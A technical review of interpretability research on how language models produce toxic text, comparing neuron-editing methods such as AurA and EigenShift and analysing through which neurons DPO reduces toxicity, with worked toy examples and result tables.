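Suppose a layer has a toxic neuron with the value vector (1, 0.5) and a harmless one with (0, 1), and their coefficients in the toxic context are 1.5 and 0.5. The output is (1.5, 1.25). To remove the push towards the insult, we want the output to be (0, 1.25), so the formula changes the toxic vector to (0.1, 0.5) and the harmless one to (-0.3, 1). The toxic vector changes more because its neuron was more active. When only the harmless neuron fires, it now pushes slightly against the insult. A rank-one edit is therefore mathematically small but can alter every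 value vector in the layer.

Beniwal and Singh tested their methods on five language models and two benchmarks, in 90 configurations. They report consistent reductions in toxicity without loss of language quality. They also scored the outputs with two safety evaluators and found that relying on one systematically underestimates toxicity. An edit that scores well on a single evaluator may therefore leave some toxic text undetected.

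### Early layers or late ones

From the same comparison, Beniwal and Singh concluded that early MLP layers encode a disproportionate share of toxicity, though the pattern varies between architectures. Other studies found toxicity in later layers. *DSCD* (2025), a study of detoxification during decoding, located the toxic layers of Llama, Mistral and Qwen models mostly in the deeper part of the network. Shaik and colleagues trained a classifier on each layer's activations and found that toxicity was easiest to detect at 60% to 80% of the depth of text-generating models. Duan and colleagues' layer-by-layer projections gave obscenities only in the middle layers and mostly symbols and function words in the final ones.

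These findings conflict less than they appear to, because the methods measure different things. Toxic and neutral prompts contain different words, and activations in the early layers are the most closely tied to those words. A swearword in the prompt will change these activations even if the early layers do nothing to produce another one. The vocabulary projection captures only the words that a layer promotes directly. Early layers could therefore respond to hostile text while middle and late layers promote obscene words in the output.

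Suppression experiments show that a component affects toxicity, but not how. Scaling an early neuron changes the input to every later layer. If toxicity falls, the neuron may have been promoting rude words, or it may have been carrying the information that the prompt was rude, which later layers used to match the prompt's rudeness.

If the second possibility were right, suppression should work best after toxic prompts. But AurA reduced toxicity proportionally more after non-toxic prompts in all seven models. Part of this difference comes from the measure, since 25 continuations of a toxic prompt will often include a toxic one even when each is fairly safe. If we roughly correct for this by assuming that every continuation in a group has the same chance of being toxic, AurA lowers that chance in Mistral-7B from 5.2% to 2.6% after toxic prompts and from 1.3% to 0.4% after non-toxic ones. AurA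 evidently does more than stop information about the prompt's hostility from reaching later layers. But it edits all layers at once, so evaluating Beniwal and Singh's conclusion would require running the same test on early layers alone.

### Neurons that detect toxicity and neurons that generate it

Shaik and colleagues object to selecting neurons by their response to toxic text, because a neuron that responds to insults may help the model recognise them without helping it write them. They argue that AurA and similar methods suppress the neurons that recognise toxic language along with those that produce it, which damages the model's understanding of such language and its general fluency.

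This is plausible, because AurA mostly tests when a neuron fires and doesn't account for what its value vector promotes. Suppose a toy neuron fires at 1.5 in response to hostile text and has the value vector (0, 1), which promotes the neutral word and so lowers the odds of an insult by a factor of 4.5. AurA would classify this neuron as a toxicity expert, and halving its coefficient would make the insult about twice as likely. A good selection method should leave such a neuron unchanged, because it would help the model calm a conversation.

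AurA raised Llama-2's perplexity on toxic Jigsaw comments from 57 to about 3,850, compared with a rise from 6 to 8 on Wikipedia. Perplexity measures how unlikely a model is to generate a text, so successful detoxification has to raise it for toxic comments. The increase does not by itself show that the model lost its ability to recognize toxicity. Asking the edited model to classify comments as toxic or harmless would test that ability.

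Shaik and colleagues also argue that single neurons are unreliable detectors. On Jigsaw comments, single neurons had an average AUROC of 54.7% across four models, while classifiers using whole layers reached 63.3%. On ToxiCN, a Chinese dataset, the figures were 56.9% and 61.0%. Most neurons that pass AurA's threshold do so narrowly. In Llama-3.1, 18.6% of neurons have an AUROC above 0.50, but only 7.1% are above 0.55. In Mistral, the shares are 23.0% and 9.5%.

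This is a fair criticism of treating every neuron above 0.5 as an expert, and it explains why zeroing all of them destroys a model. It applies less to AurA, which multiplies a neuron with an AUROC between 0.50 and 0.55 by at least 0.9. The averages are also a poor guide to the best neurons. AurA's smallest factors imply that some individual neurons reach an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.9, well above the 63.3% for whole layers, though the models and sentences differ.

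If most neurons responded at random, about half would have an AUROC above 0.5, but only 11% to 23% do. A neuron with an AUROC of 0.4 carries as much information as one with 0.6, only in reverse. Text length may explain the low share. The maximum over many tokens tends to be higher than over a few, so if the toxic comments are shorter, most neurons will score below 0.5 whatever they detect. Comparing texts of equal length would show how much this affects both AurA's selection and the criticism of it.

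### EigenShift

As an alternative, Shaik and colleagues propose EigenShift, which edits the output embedding matrix and leaves all the MLP neurons alone. They first apply singular value decomposition to the matrix,

W = U Σ Vᵀ

where this V is unrelated to the value vectors. Each column v_i of V is a direction in the final residual stream. The matching column u_i of U gives the tokens that the direction promotes or suppresses, and the singular value σ_i in Σ sets how strongly it does so.

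They then let the model generate text and use a classifier to mark the toxic tokens. For each direction, they compare the average of v_i · h just before toxic tokens with its average for non-toxic text, where h is the final residual stream. They select the directions with the largest differences and multiply their singular values by a factor α below 1. This method targets generation more directly than AurA does because it selects directions using the moment before the model writes a toxic word.

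The edit has the same effect as changing the final stream to

h' = h - (1 - α)(v_i · h) v_i

for each selected direction. This resembles Lee and colleagues' subtraction of a toxic vector, except that the amount depends on the context. In the toy model, the directions are simply (1, 0) for the insult and (0, 1) for the neutral word. With α = 0.5, a stream of (2, 1) becomes (1, 1). Since the insult's embedding is (2, 0), its score drops from 4 to 2 while the neutral word's score stays at 1, so the odds of the insult fall by a factor of exp(2), or about 7.4. A stream of (0, 1) doesn't change, whereas a fixed subtraction would push it away from the insult anyway. The method has a drawback when the stream points the other way. A stream of (-1, 1) becomes (-0.5, 1), which makes the insult more likely.

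Shaik and colleagues compared EigenShift with their own implementation of AurA on RealToxicityPrompts. The reductions below are calculated from their toxicity scores because some of the percentages they report for MPT-7B and Falcon-7B don't match those scores.

| Model | Reduction with AurA | Reduction with EigenShift | Perplexity before | After AurA | After EigenShift |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
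| Llama-2-7B | 68% | 58% | 6.23 | 19.30 | 9.84 |
| Mistral-7B | 32% | 53% | 6.26 | 8.26 | 9.89 |
| GPT-2 XL | 8% | 9% | 22.14 | 20.64 | 21.97 |
| MPT-7B | 75% | 79% | 6.80 | 7.66 | 6.90 |
| Falcon-7B | 70% | 67% | 8.99 | 10.29 | 9.33 |

EigenShift is clearly better than AurA only on MPT-7B, where it removed more toxicity and raised perplexity less. On Llama-2 and Falcon it removed less toxicity but raised perplexity less, and on Mistral it removed more toxicity but raised perplexity more. Neither method achieved much on GPT-2 XL. Shaik and colleagues score each method by the harmonic mean of the toxicity reduction and 1 / (1 + the proportional change in perplexity). With the reductions in the table, EigenShift scores higher than AurA on all five models, but its lead on Falcon is only about one percentage point.

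The AurA figures also differ a good deal from the original ones. Suau and colleagues measured a perplexity of 7.96 for Llama-2 after AurA, while Shaik and colleagues measured 19.30, so much of EigenShift's advantage on that model may depend on how AurA was implemented. The gap is even larger for zeroing, where Shaik and colleagues report a perplexity above 43,000 for Llama-2, while Suau and colleagues kept it to 7.92 by limiting the number of neurons they zeroed.

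The selection rule also has a weakness, because it ranks directions by their signed difference even though singular value decomposition leaves the sign of each direction arbitrary. Reversing both v_i and u_i gives the same matrix. A direction with a large negative difference is therefore as closely tied to toxicity as one with a large positive difference, yet the rule ranks it last. Ranking by absolute difference would avoid this.

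Shaik and colleagues take EigenShift's results as support for separating detection from generation. EigenShift leaves the model's internal recognition of toxicity intact, but only because it changes nothing before the output matrix, and any other edit to that matrix would do the same. To show that AurA's damage comes from silencing detectors, one would have to sort the neurons it dampens by what their value vectors promote, then dampen those that promote toxic words separately from those that only respond to them.

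## How much of DPO's effect passes through toxic value vectors

DPO lowers toxicity without anyone choosing which neurons to change, so comparing a model before and after training shows whether DPO acts specifically on the toxic value vectors. Lee and colleagues concluded in 2024 that DPO leaves these vectors in place but makes their neurons fire less. Yang and colleagues then found that this lower firing explains about 24% of the reduction in toxicity in GPT-2 Medium, about 16% in Mistral-7B, and only about 3% in Llama-3.1-8B and Gemma-2-2B.

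### The DPO loss and the training pairs

DPO trains on pairs of continuations of the same prompt w, a preferred one (y+) and a rejected one (y-). For each continuation, it divides the probability under the model in training, π_θ, by the probability under a frozen copy of the original, π_ref:

P = π_θ(y+ | w) / π_ref(y+ | w)

N = π_θ(y- | w) / π_ref(y- | w)

loss = -log σ(β log P - β log N)

Here σ is the logistic function and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the two ratios. Both ratios start at 1, so the loss starts at -log 0.5, or 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the polite continuation and makes the toxic one ten times less likely, the loss falls to 0.55 with β = 0.1, the value used for GPT-2. It would fall by the same amount if the polite continuation became half as likely and the toxic one forty times less likely, because only the ratio of P to N matters. The probability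 of a continuation is the product of its tokens' probabilities, so lowering one obscenity from 50% to 5% is enough for a tenfold drop, and the loss does not specify which weights should change.

Lee and colleagues built 24,576 pairs of preferred and rejected continuations from sentences in Wikitext-2. The preferred text was GPT-2's most likely continuation. They generated the rejected text with PPLM, which shifts a model's activations during generation to raise a classifier's score, and they used their toxicity probe as the classifier. Since the preferred text was already what GPT-2 would write, the model mainly had to learn to avoid the toxic alternative.

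DPO trained GPT-2 to avoid text that PPLM had generated by pushing the model towards the probe's toxic direction, so a measurement along the same probe may show a clearer effect than one along another toxic direction. However, the training used encyclopaedic sentences as prompts and still worked on the very different challenge prompts. Toxicity in GPT-2 Medium fell from 0.453 to 0.208, while perplexity rose by about 8%.

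### How DPO bypasses the toxic neurons

DPO hardly changed the model's weights. Lee and colleagues compared every parameter before and after training and found cosine similarities above 0.99, including for the toxic value vectors and their keys. The value vectors still promote the same words, and people with access to the model can reactivate them.

Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes are so small because this kind of training commonly penalises a model for moving away from its original output probabilities. The training schedule probably contributed too. The loss stopped improving after about 6,700 pairs, which is roughly 1,700 updates at the batch size of 4 they list. At their listed learning rate of one millionth, their optimiser, RMSprop, moves a typical weight by about one millionth per update. Even if every update had pushed a weight the same way, it would have moved by only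 about 0.002.

Toxicity fell because the toxic neurons received a different input. If training adds an offset δ to the residual stream x, its dot product with a neuron's key k becomes

k · (x + δ) = k · x + k · δ

Suppose the offset lowers the toy neuron's dot product from 1.6 to 0.5. The coefficient then falls from 1.5 to 0.35, and the insult's probability falls from about 9% to about 1.7%, even though the key and value vectors are unchanged.

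Many tiny changes can add up to such an offset. In GPT-2 Medium, 77,824 MLP neurons come before layer 19, which contains neuron 770. If each contributed -0.000014 on average, the dot product would fall by 1.1. Lee and colleagues found that DPO had shifted the residual streams at layer 19 in a consistent direction, away from the region where neuron 770 fires. The average coefficients of the leading toxic neurons also fell.

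Lee and colleagues were surprised to find that most value vectors in the layers just before layer 19 had moved in the opposite direction to the offset. They attribute this to GPT-2's coefficients being mostly negative, since a negative coefficient reverses the direction of a value vector's change before it reaches the residual stream.

In fact, this is what gradient descent should produce. Let g be the gradient of the loss with respect to the layer's output. The gradient for value vector v_i is then m_i g, so a step of size η changes v_i by -η m_i g. The neuron's output changes by m_i times this amount:

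-η m_i² g

The squared coefficient is never negative, so every neuron's output moves in the direction that lowers the loss. If a neuron's coefficient is negative, its value vector moves in the opposite direction.

The cosine similarities support the idea of a distributed offset, but they compare only directions. They don't show how much of the offset came from the value vectors and how much from attention layers or key vectors, which also changed slightly. Copying only the changed value vectors into the original GPT-2 would test how much they contribute.

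In Llama-2-7B, the toxic value vectors also remained after DPO, but Lee and colleagues did not find the same pattern of shifts in earlier value vectors. Instead, both factors of the gated coefficient shrank for the leading toxic neurons. Halving each factor cuts the coefficient to a quarter, so modest reductions in both can greatly weaken a neuron's contribution. This finding doesn't explain why the factors shrank. Since the gate weights barely changed, a shift in the residual stream entering the layer seems the most likely cause in Llama-2 as well.

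An offset can also reduce toxicity without acting through toxic neurons, because it stays in the residual stream and reaches the output. In the toy model, an offset of (-0.5, 0) lowers the insult's score by 1 and cuts its odds by a factor of 2.7, even if no neuron's activation changes. Lee and colleagues showed that toxic neurons fire less after DPO, but not how much of the drop in toxicity results from this reduced firing.

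### Giving toxic neurons their post-DPO coefficients

Yang and colleagues used activation patching to separate the two routes. In the original model, they set each chosen neuron's coefficient to its average in the DPO-trained model, taken over the challenge prompts and 20 generated tokens per prompt. If DPO works by reducing the toxic neurons' activations, patching those neurons should reproduce most of its effect.

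They patched the 256 neurons whose value vectors point most directly along the toxicity probe. In GPT-2 Medium, toxicity fell from 0.545 to 0.465, while full DPO training brought it down to 0.210. The patch therefore reproduced

(0.545 - 0.465) / (0.545 - 0.210) = 0.080 / 0.335 = 23.9%

of the reduction. They also patched the smaller set of neurons that promote at least one toxic token among their top ten.

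| Model | Before | Top 256 patched | After DPO | Share, top 256 | Share, neurons with toxic tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.465 | 0.210 | 23.9% | 19.7% (59 neurons) |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.241 | 3.1% | 2.0% (7 neurons) |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.482 | 0.245 | 2.5% | 0.4% (3 neurons) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.455 | 0.191 | 16.5% | 0.6% (14 neurons) |

With 1,199 prompts, the drop of 0.001 from patching Gemma's three neurons is equivalent to one continuation going from fully toxic to harmless. Patching Gemma's top 256 neurons is equivalent to about seven such changes, compared with about 96 in GPT-2. The difference between 2.5% and 3.1% therefore means little, but the gap between GPT-2 and the other two models is clear.

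A set of 256 neurons makes up 0.26% of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 Medium but only 0.06% in Llama, which is larger. This difference can't explain the whole gap, because Mistral has as many neurons as Llama and its top 256 account for five times as much of DPO's effect. In Mistral, the 14 neurons with toxic tokens reproduced almost none of the reduction, so nearly all of the 16.5% depends on neurons that the token test misses because their top tokens look harmless.

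The patch also differs from DPO in that it replaces a coefficient that varies from token to token with a constant. Suppose a neuron fires at 5 on one token in a hundred, and DPO lowers this to 3. The patch holds the neuron at its post-DPO average, about 0.03, on every token, which removes the burst that DPO only weakened. Some of the measured drop in toxicity could therefore come from holding neurons constant, in which case the true shares are smaller than the reported ones. Patching the same neurons with their pre-DPO averages would show how much of the drop comes from this.

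Andrew Lee co-wrote the 2025 paper, in which the original explanation is described as "incomplete". Lee is almost certainly also the first author of the 2024 paper, so the 2025 paper appears to be a correction of Lee's own earlier work. Lee was at Michigan in 2024 and at Harvard in 2025, and has published with Martin Wattenberg, a co-author of the 2024 paper who was already at Harvard.

### Why earlier versions reported 31.8% and 4.9%

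Two abstracts from 2024 give different figures for GPT-2 Medium. Yang and colleagues reported in *Ablation is Not Enough to Emulate DPO* that dampened toxic neurons account for 31.8% of DPO's toxicity reduction. The figure is 4.9% according to Yang, Sondej and colleagues (2024), in *Toxic Neurons Aren’t Enough to Explain DPO*. Neither number comes from scoring generated text. Both come from projecting each neuron's output onto the toxicity probe W:

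change_i = (m_before v_before - m_after v_after) · W / |W|

A positive result means that the neuron writes less along the toxic direction after DPO.

The gap between the two figures probably comes from how a toxic neuron is defined. *Beyond Toxic Neurons* (Yang, Sondej and colleagues, 2024), the longer account, takes the 128 neurons closest to the probe and counts only those whose positive coefficients fell. Only 36 of the 128 had positive coefficients before DPO. The 31.8% looks more like the combined contribution of all neurons in the model that point even slightly along the probe and fire less positively after DPO. In *Beyond Toxic Neurons*, that group and one of the anti-toxic groups together account for 69.1% of the reduction, so the first group alone could account for 31.8%.

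The 4.9% is also much lower than the result of a patching test on the same neurons. When Yang and colleagues patched the 36 positively firing neurons, the Perspective score fell from 0.453 to 0.409. DPO lowered it to 0.208, so patching reproduced 18% of DPO's effect. Patching all 128 neurons lowered the score to 0.404, or 20% of the effect, which is close to the 23.9% they later got with 256 neurons and Detoxify.

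Two differences between the measures can explain this. First, projection measures only what a neuron writes along the probe, while patching also captures how later layers respond and whether the most likely next word changes. Second, the 4.9% appears to be a share of the gross reduction, summed over the 58% of neurons that write less along the probe after DPO. The other neurons write more along it and cancel much of that reduction. For example, if the first group lowers the projection by 100 units and the second raises it by 80, the net reduction is 20 units. A few neurons that lower it by 4.9 units then account for 4.9% of the gross reduction but almost a quarter of the net reduction.

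For the question of how much toxic text DPO prevents by quietening these neurons, the patching result is the more useful figure.

### DPO's route and the neurons' whole contribution

Patching measures how much of DPO's effect passes through the neurons, but not how much toxicity they cause. Suppose a neuron produced 30% of a model's toxic text but DPO left its coefficient unchanged. Patching it would change nothing, so its share of DPO's effect would be zero, even though deleting it would reduce toxicity substantially. The 3.1% for Llama could therefore mean that its top 256 neurons cause little toxicity, or that DPO barely changed their coefficients.

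In GPT-2, Yang and colleagues also zeroed the neurons they had patched. Zeroing the 36 positively firing neurons lowered toxicity to 0.398, only slightly lower than the 0.409 from patching. Zeroing all 128 gave 0.409, slightly worse than patching them. DPO had therefore already removed most of what these neurons contributed, and in GPT-2 they account for a modest share of both the toxicity and DPO's effect. The comparison would be more valuable in Llama and Gemma, where patching reproduces so little of DPO's effect.

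*Detoxifying LLMs via Representation Erasure-Based Preference Optimization* (2026) compares DPO with REPO, another detoxification method, which trains a model to erase its internal representations of toxic text. REPO's changes were concentrated in the deeper layers and almost entirely at the toxic tokens, while DPO's were smaller and spread over more tokens and layers. Part of the diffuseness that Yang and colleagues found therefore comes from DPO and needn't reflect how the original model stores toxicity. REPO's changes could still involve many neurons within the layers and tokens it affects.

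The effects of patching different groups of neurons also don't simply add. In the 2024 experiments on GPT-2, Yang and colleagues patched the toxic-aligned neurons that fired less positively after DPO, and toxicity fell by 0.118. Patching the anti-toxic neurons that fired less negatively lowered it by 0.043. Patching both groups together lowered it by 0.214, a third more than the sum. An obscenity may stay the most likely next word until several changes together lower its probability enough, so a group that has little effect alone can still matter in combination. The reverse experiment would restore the original coefficients of the top 256 neurons in the DPO-trained model. If that brought back much more than 24% of the toxicity, DPO would depend on those neurons more than the forward test suggests.

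### Four groups of neurons

The toxic neurons account for so little of DPO's effect that most of it must come from elsewhere. Yang and colleagues sorted every neuron that writes less along the toxicity probe after DPO by whether its value vector points along or against the probe and whether its coefficient was positive or negative before training. The table shows how each group's coefficients changed and the group's share of the sorted neurons.

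| Group | Value vector | Coefficient before DPO | Change after DPO | GPT-2 | Llama | Gemma | Mistral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TP | toxic | positive | decreases | 6.9% | 25.4% | 28.8% | 29.7% |
| TN | toxic | negative | becomes more negative | 39.1% | 24.4% | 21.3% | 20.3% |
| AP | anti-toxic | positive | increases | 3.2% | 24.6% | 21.3% | 20.2% |
| AN | anti-toxic | negative | becomes less negative | 50.9% | 25.5% | 28.6% | 29.8% |

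The AN neurons promoted toxic words, so moving their coefficients toward zero makes the text less toxic. The toxic neurons that the 2024 account describes as dampened all belong to TP, which contains only 6.9% of the sorted neurons in GPT-2.

To test the groups, Yang and colleagues patched them into the original models one after another, keeping the earlier patches in place.

| Model | Before | TP | TP and AN | TP, AN and TN | All four | After DPO |
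|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.545 | 0.407 | 0.216 | 0.194 | 0.139 | 0.210 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.496 | 0.488 | 0.465 | 0.391 | 0.278 | 0.241 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.488 | 0.470 | 0.337 | 0.307 | 0.260 | 0.245 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.507 | 0.502 | 0.307 | 0.238 | 0.138 | 0.191 |

Patching all four groups reduced toxicity more than DPO did in GPT-2 and Mistral. It reproduced about 85% of DPO's effect in Llama and 94% in Gemma. Perplexity hardly changed, but F1 fell by 12% in GPT-2 and 8% in Llama, so the patched models generated worse text.

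The Mistral results show that the number of neurons in a patch is a poor guide to its effect. Patching the TP group, about 70,000 neurons, lowered toxicity by only 0.005, whereas patching the 256 neurons closest to the probe lowered it by 0.052. The difference may come from toxic-aligned neurons with negative coefficients, which the 256 can include but TP leaves out.

The four groups show less about DPO than their success might suggest. Any neuron that writes less along the probe must fall into one of them, because its value vector is either toxic-aligned or anti-toxic and its coefficient is either positive or negative. The selection also determines the direction of each group's shift. Value vectors barely change, so a toxic-aligned neuron can write less along the probe only if its coefficient falls, and an anti-toxic neuron only if its coefficient rises. The group sizes are also roughly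 what the coefficients' signs alone would give. About 87% of GPT-2's neurons have negative coefficients, and the two negative-coefficient groups, TN and AN, make up 90% of its sorted neurons. In the three newer models, both shares are half.

The experiment shows that DPO's effect is the balance of two large opposing effects. After training, between 52% and 58% of the neurons in each model write less along the probe, and the rest write more. When Yang and colleagues patched only the neurons that write more, toxicity rose to 0.853 in GPT-2, 0.536 in Llama, 0.686 in Gemma and 0.611 in Mistral. Patching the neurons that write less lowers toxicity. Both patches hold neurons constant but have opposite effects, so the direction of the shifts matters.

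Most of the individual shifts look like noise. The correlation between a neuron's shift and its alignment with the probe was 0.004 or less in all four models, and Yang and colleagues describe the shifts as "largely random". The four-group patch keeps only the shifts that happen to reduce the projection and drops those that increase it, so there is good reason to expect it to reduce toxicity more than DPO does. One control would be to give every neuron a random shift of similar size and patch only the shifts that point away from the probe. If toxicity fell as far, the four-group result would be evidence about the probe more than about DPO.

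The shifts can't be entirely random, because tens of thousands of neurons shifting independently would almost never reach 58% by chance. A small bias across the whole network is consistent with the distributed offset that Lee and colleagues described. In their 2024 account, this offset keeps toxic neurons from firing, but the patching results indicate that most of its effect reaches the output in other ways, especially in the newer models.

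### Shifting about half of all neurons by 1%

Yang and colleagues then built an edit that needs no DPO training. They divided all neurons by alignment and sign, took a fraction β from each group, and changed the coefficients by a proportion α in the direction that lowers the projection. With α = 0.01, TP and AN coefficients shrink by 1%, and TN and AP coefficients grow by 1%. They found the best balance between toxicity and language quality at β = 0.55, or 55% of the neurons.

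Such small changes can matter because they all push the same way. In the toy model, the reversed vector (-1, -0.5) with a coefficient of -0.1 adds 0.15 to the logarithm of the insult's odds. Shrinking the coefficient by 1% removes 0.0015 of that. The same change across 1,500 such neurons lowers the odds by a factor of 9.5, enough to cancel the one strongly firing toxic neuron. Llama has about 250,000 neurons in the edited 55%.

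The table compares the edit with DPO.

| Model | Toxicity, DPO | Toxicity, edit | Perplexity, DPO | Perplexity, edit | F1, unmodified | F1, DPO | F1, edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 Medium | 0.210 | 0.203 | 23.3 | 21.8 | 0.193 | 0.195 | 0.183 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.241 | 0.241 | 14.7 | 7.1 | 0.225 | 0.221 | 0.196 |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.245 | 0.216 | 172 | 96 | 0.231 | 0.228 | 0.210 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.191 | 0.125 | 7.5 | 5.9 | 0.221 | 0.223 | 0.202 |

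The edit matches DPO in Llama and beats it in the other three models, most clearly in Mistral. It also keeps perplexity close to that of the unmodified model, while DPO doubles it in Llama. But the edit lowers F1 by 5% in GPT-2, 13% in Llama and 9% in Gemma, whereas DPO changes it by less than 2% in each. In Mistral, the edit lowers F1 by 9% or 13%, depending on which of the paper's two values for the unmodified model is used (0.221 or 0.231). Yang and colleagues call the drop slight, but F1 deserves at least as much attention as perplexity here, because the method is meant to change generated text and only F1 scores the text the model generates.

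Editing 80% of the neurons lowers toxicity much further, to 0.045 in Llama and 0.038 in Mistral. F1 then drops to 0.186 and 0.179.

Another result is hard to reconcile with the idea that the 1% shifts reduce toxicity. Yang and colleagues also tried shifting half the neurons by 5%. This should have about four and a half times the effect of shifting 55% of them by 1%, yet toxicity ended higher in every model, at 0.299 instead of 0.241 in Llama and 0.264 instead of 0.125 in Mistral. The number of edited neurons evidently matters a great deal, and the size of the shift matters much less than expected.

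Averaging might explain this. The formula for the edit uses the same symbol that the projection formula uses for a coefficient averaged over all prompts and tokens. If the edit starts from these averages, it holds more than half of the model's neurons at constant values, so they no longer respond to the prompt, which could lower both toxicity and F1. If it starts from each token's own coefficient, the weaker effect of the larger shift remains unexplained. Repeating the edit with a shift of 0% would settle this, since it should change nothing unless holding the neurons constant has an effect.

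The version that replaces the trained probe with a direction built from ten word embeddings is less effective. With 55% of the neurons edited, toxicity was higher than after DPO in all four models, at 0.282 in GPT-2 and 0.318 in Llama. Editing 60% brought toxicity below DPO's level in Gemma and Mistral. Llama needed 80%, and its perplexity rose from 7 to about 340.

Yang and colleagues acknowledge that a single probe direction may miss distinct kinds of toxicity. When they tried three directions for GPT-2, 74.3% of the neurons wrote less along at least one direction after DPO and more along another, so the four groups no longer had a consistent meaning. They also assume that a neuron contributes in proportion to its projection, although toxicity might depend on more complex combinations of neurons. They expect similar groups to appear when DPO trains a model on other binary distinctions,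 such as biased versus unbiased text, but they tested only toxicity.

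## Why toxicity survives the removal of its most toxic vectors

Zeroing the 500 value vectors closest to the toxicity probe left about five sixths of GPT-2 Medium's toxicity in place. Duan and colleagues explain that an MLP layer passes on only the sum of its scaled value vectors, so the remaining vectors can still add up to the toxic direction even if none of them looks toxic by itself. This is mathematically possible, but it is less certain that it happens in a real model.

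### How harmless-looking vectors add up

Suppose (1, 0) is the toxic direction and a layer has no value vector along it. It does have the vectors (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, -0.5). If both neurons fire with a coefficient of 1, the second components cancel:

(0.5, 0.5) + (0.5, -0.5) = (1, 0)

The layer writes exactly what a single, purely toxic neuron would have written.

In two dimensions, each of these vectors has a cosine of 0.71 with the toxic direction, so a probe ranking would find both. In GPT-2 Medium's 1,024 dimensions, the toxic part of each vector can be much smaller. A thousand vectors of length 1, each with a cosine of 0.03 and a coefficient of 0.1, together contribute 3 units along the toxic direction. A cosine of 0.03 is no more than chance would produce, so no ranking could pick these vectors out.

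The same arithmetic explains why deleting an obviously toxic neuron can have a modest effect. Suppose one strong neuron contributes 2 units along the toxic direction and 4,000 weak ones contribute 0.001 each. The total is 6 units, so deleting the strong neuron removes only a third. Deleting 499 of the weak neurons as well removes only about another half unit.

### Flipping the signs of the coefficients

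To test whether the sum controls toxicity, Duan and colleagues changed the signs of the coefficients but kept their sizes. Their description is brief, but they seem to have given each coefficient the same sign as its value vector's cosine similarity with the probe, so that every neuron pushed towards toxic words. In a second run, they used the opposite signs to make every neuron push away from toxic words.

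In a 2025 preprint, Duan and colleagues reported that GPT-2 Medium's toxicity score, which is 0.480 for the unedited model, came close to 1.00 in the first run and fell towards zero in the second. In Qwen3-0.6B-Base, toxicity stayed high in the first run and fell almost to zero in the second. They conclude that toxicity comes from a "cumulative directional bias" in the output of the MLP layers.

The effect is so large because the contributions stop cancelling. If 4,000 neurons each contribute 0.001 with random signs, the total is typically about 0.06 units in either direction. With matching signs it is 4 units, more than sixty times as much. Making the signs match also takes the model far outside its normal range. A GPT-2 neuron that fires at 5 may end up at -5, far below anything GELU can produce. Duan and colleagues report only toxicity scores for these runs, which can't show whether the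 output is still coherent, since a string of meaningless fragments would also score near zero.

The experiment shows that pushing the whole network along one direction is enough to make its output toxic. It provides little evidence about the 500 deleted vectors, because it aligned the signs of all the vectors, including the most toxic ones. A closer test would zero the 500 first and then align the signs of the rest.

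### What the remaining vectors could write and what they do write

Each layer of GPT-2 Medium has 4,096 value vectors, while the residual stream has 1,024 dimensions. Unless the vectors are arranged in an unusual way, any 1,024 of them can be combined to produce every direction in the stream. A layer would have to lose 3,073 vectors before too few remained to do this, and deleting 500 from the whole model removes an average of only 21 per layer. Llama-3.1-8B has a similar surplus, with 14,336 value vectors per layer and 4,096 dimensions.

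This proves that reconstruction is possible if the coefficients can be chosen freely. But in a real layer they can't be, because all 4,096 coefficients depend on the same 1,024 numbers in the residual stream, and GELU rules out large negative values. The argument also applies to every direction, toxic or not. It would still hold if zeroing 500 vectors had removed all the toxicity, so it can't explain why so much remained.

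Deleting one value vector leaves the other contributions in the same layer unchanged, because each coefficient depends on the residual stream that enters the layer. If the sum of those contributions promotes toxicity after the deletion, it already did before. The word "reconstructed" is therefore also misleading within a single layer, because it suggests that the layer reacts to the deletion.

### Telling redundancy from compensation

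However, the deletion changes the residual stream that later layers read, so their output can change too. The surviving toxicity could therefore come from redundancy, where other components were already writing along the toxic direction, or from compensation, where later components write more along it than before. Compensation is plausible because, for example, a late neuron that suppresses an obscenity when it is already likely would suppress it less once an earlier deletion had made it less likely. Layer normalisation can have a similar effect, since it may scale up what remains when the deletion reduces the stream's norm.

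To tell redundancy from compensation, one would run the original and edited models on the same fixed text and measure how much each remaining neuron and attention layer writes along the toxic direction. In the example with 6 units, the weak neurons contribute 4 before the deletion. If they still contribute 4 afterwards, the explanation is redundancy. If they contribute 5.5, compensation has made up three quarters of the loss. The text is fixed because the two models would otherwise soon be responding to different words.

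A second test would zero the toxic neurons while holding the later layers' coefficients and attention outputs at their original values. If toxicity fell further than it does when the later layers can change, those changes must have been restoring some of it. Duan and colleagues ran neither test, so their results fit both explanations.

The best available evidence favours redundancy. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO*, Uppaal, He and colleagues (2024) removed toxic directions from the MLP layers of GPT-2 Medium and tracked the tokens whose probabilities changed most. Editing all the layers together had nearly the same effect as the sum of the changes from editing each layer alone. If unedited layers restored what an edited layer had lost, each single edit would look weak and the joint edit would do much more than their sum.

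This makes strong compensation between MLP layers unlikely, at least in GPT-2 Medium. But the test removed directions rather than particular neurons, and later layers might respond differently to the loss of neurons. Uppaal and colleagues also did not edit the attention layers, so those layers could have compensated in both the single and joint edits.

### Neurons that serve several concepts

Redundancy is less surprising if neurons don't each represent one concept. Suppose the first number in the residual stream measures insults and the second measures sports terms. Neuron A has the value vector (1, 1) and neuron B has (1, -1). When both have activation 1, the layer writes (2, 0), which has only an insult component. When A's activation is 1 and B's is -1, it writes (0, 2), which has only a sports component. The two neurons can therefore produce either concept together, though neither is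 dedicated to insults.

In the first case, deleting A leaves (1, -1), so half the push towards insults remains and the layer also pushes against sports terms. In the second case, deleting A leaves (-1, 1), which halves the push towards sports terms even though they are unrelated to toxicity.

In superposition, a model stores more concepts than it has neurons or dimensions. A stream of 1,024 numbers has at most 1,024 directions that are exactly perpendicular to one another, but far more that are nearly perpendicular. Concepts stored along these nearly perpendicular directions interfere a little with one another, which the model can tolerate if only a few are active at a time. As a result, each neuron contributes to several concepts, and each concept uses many neurons.

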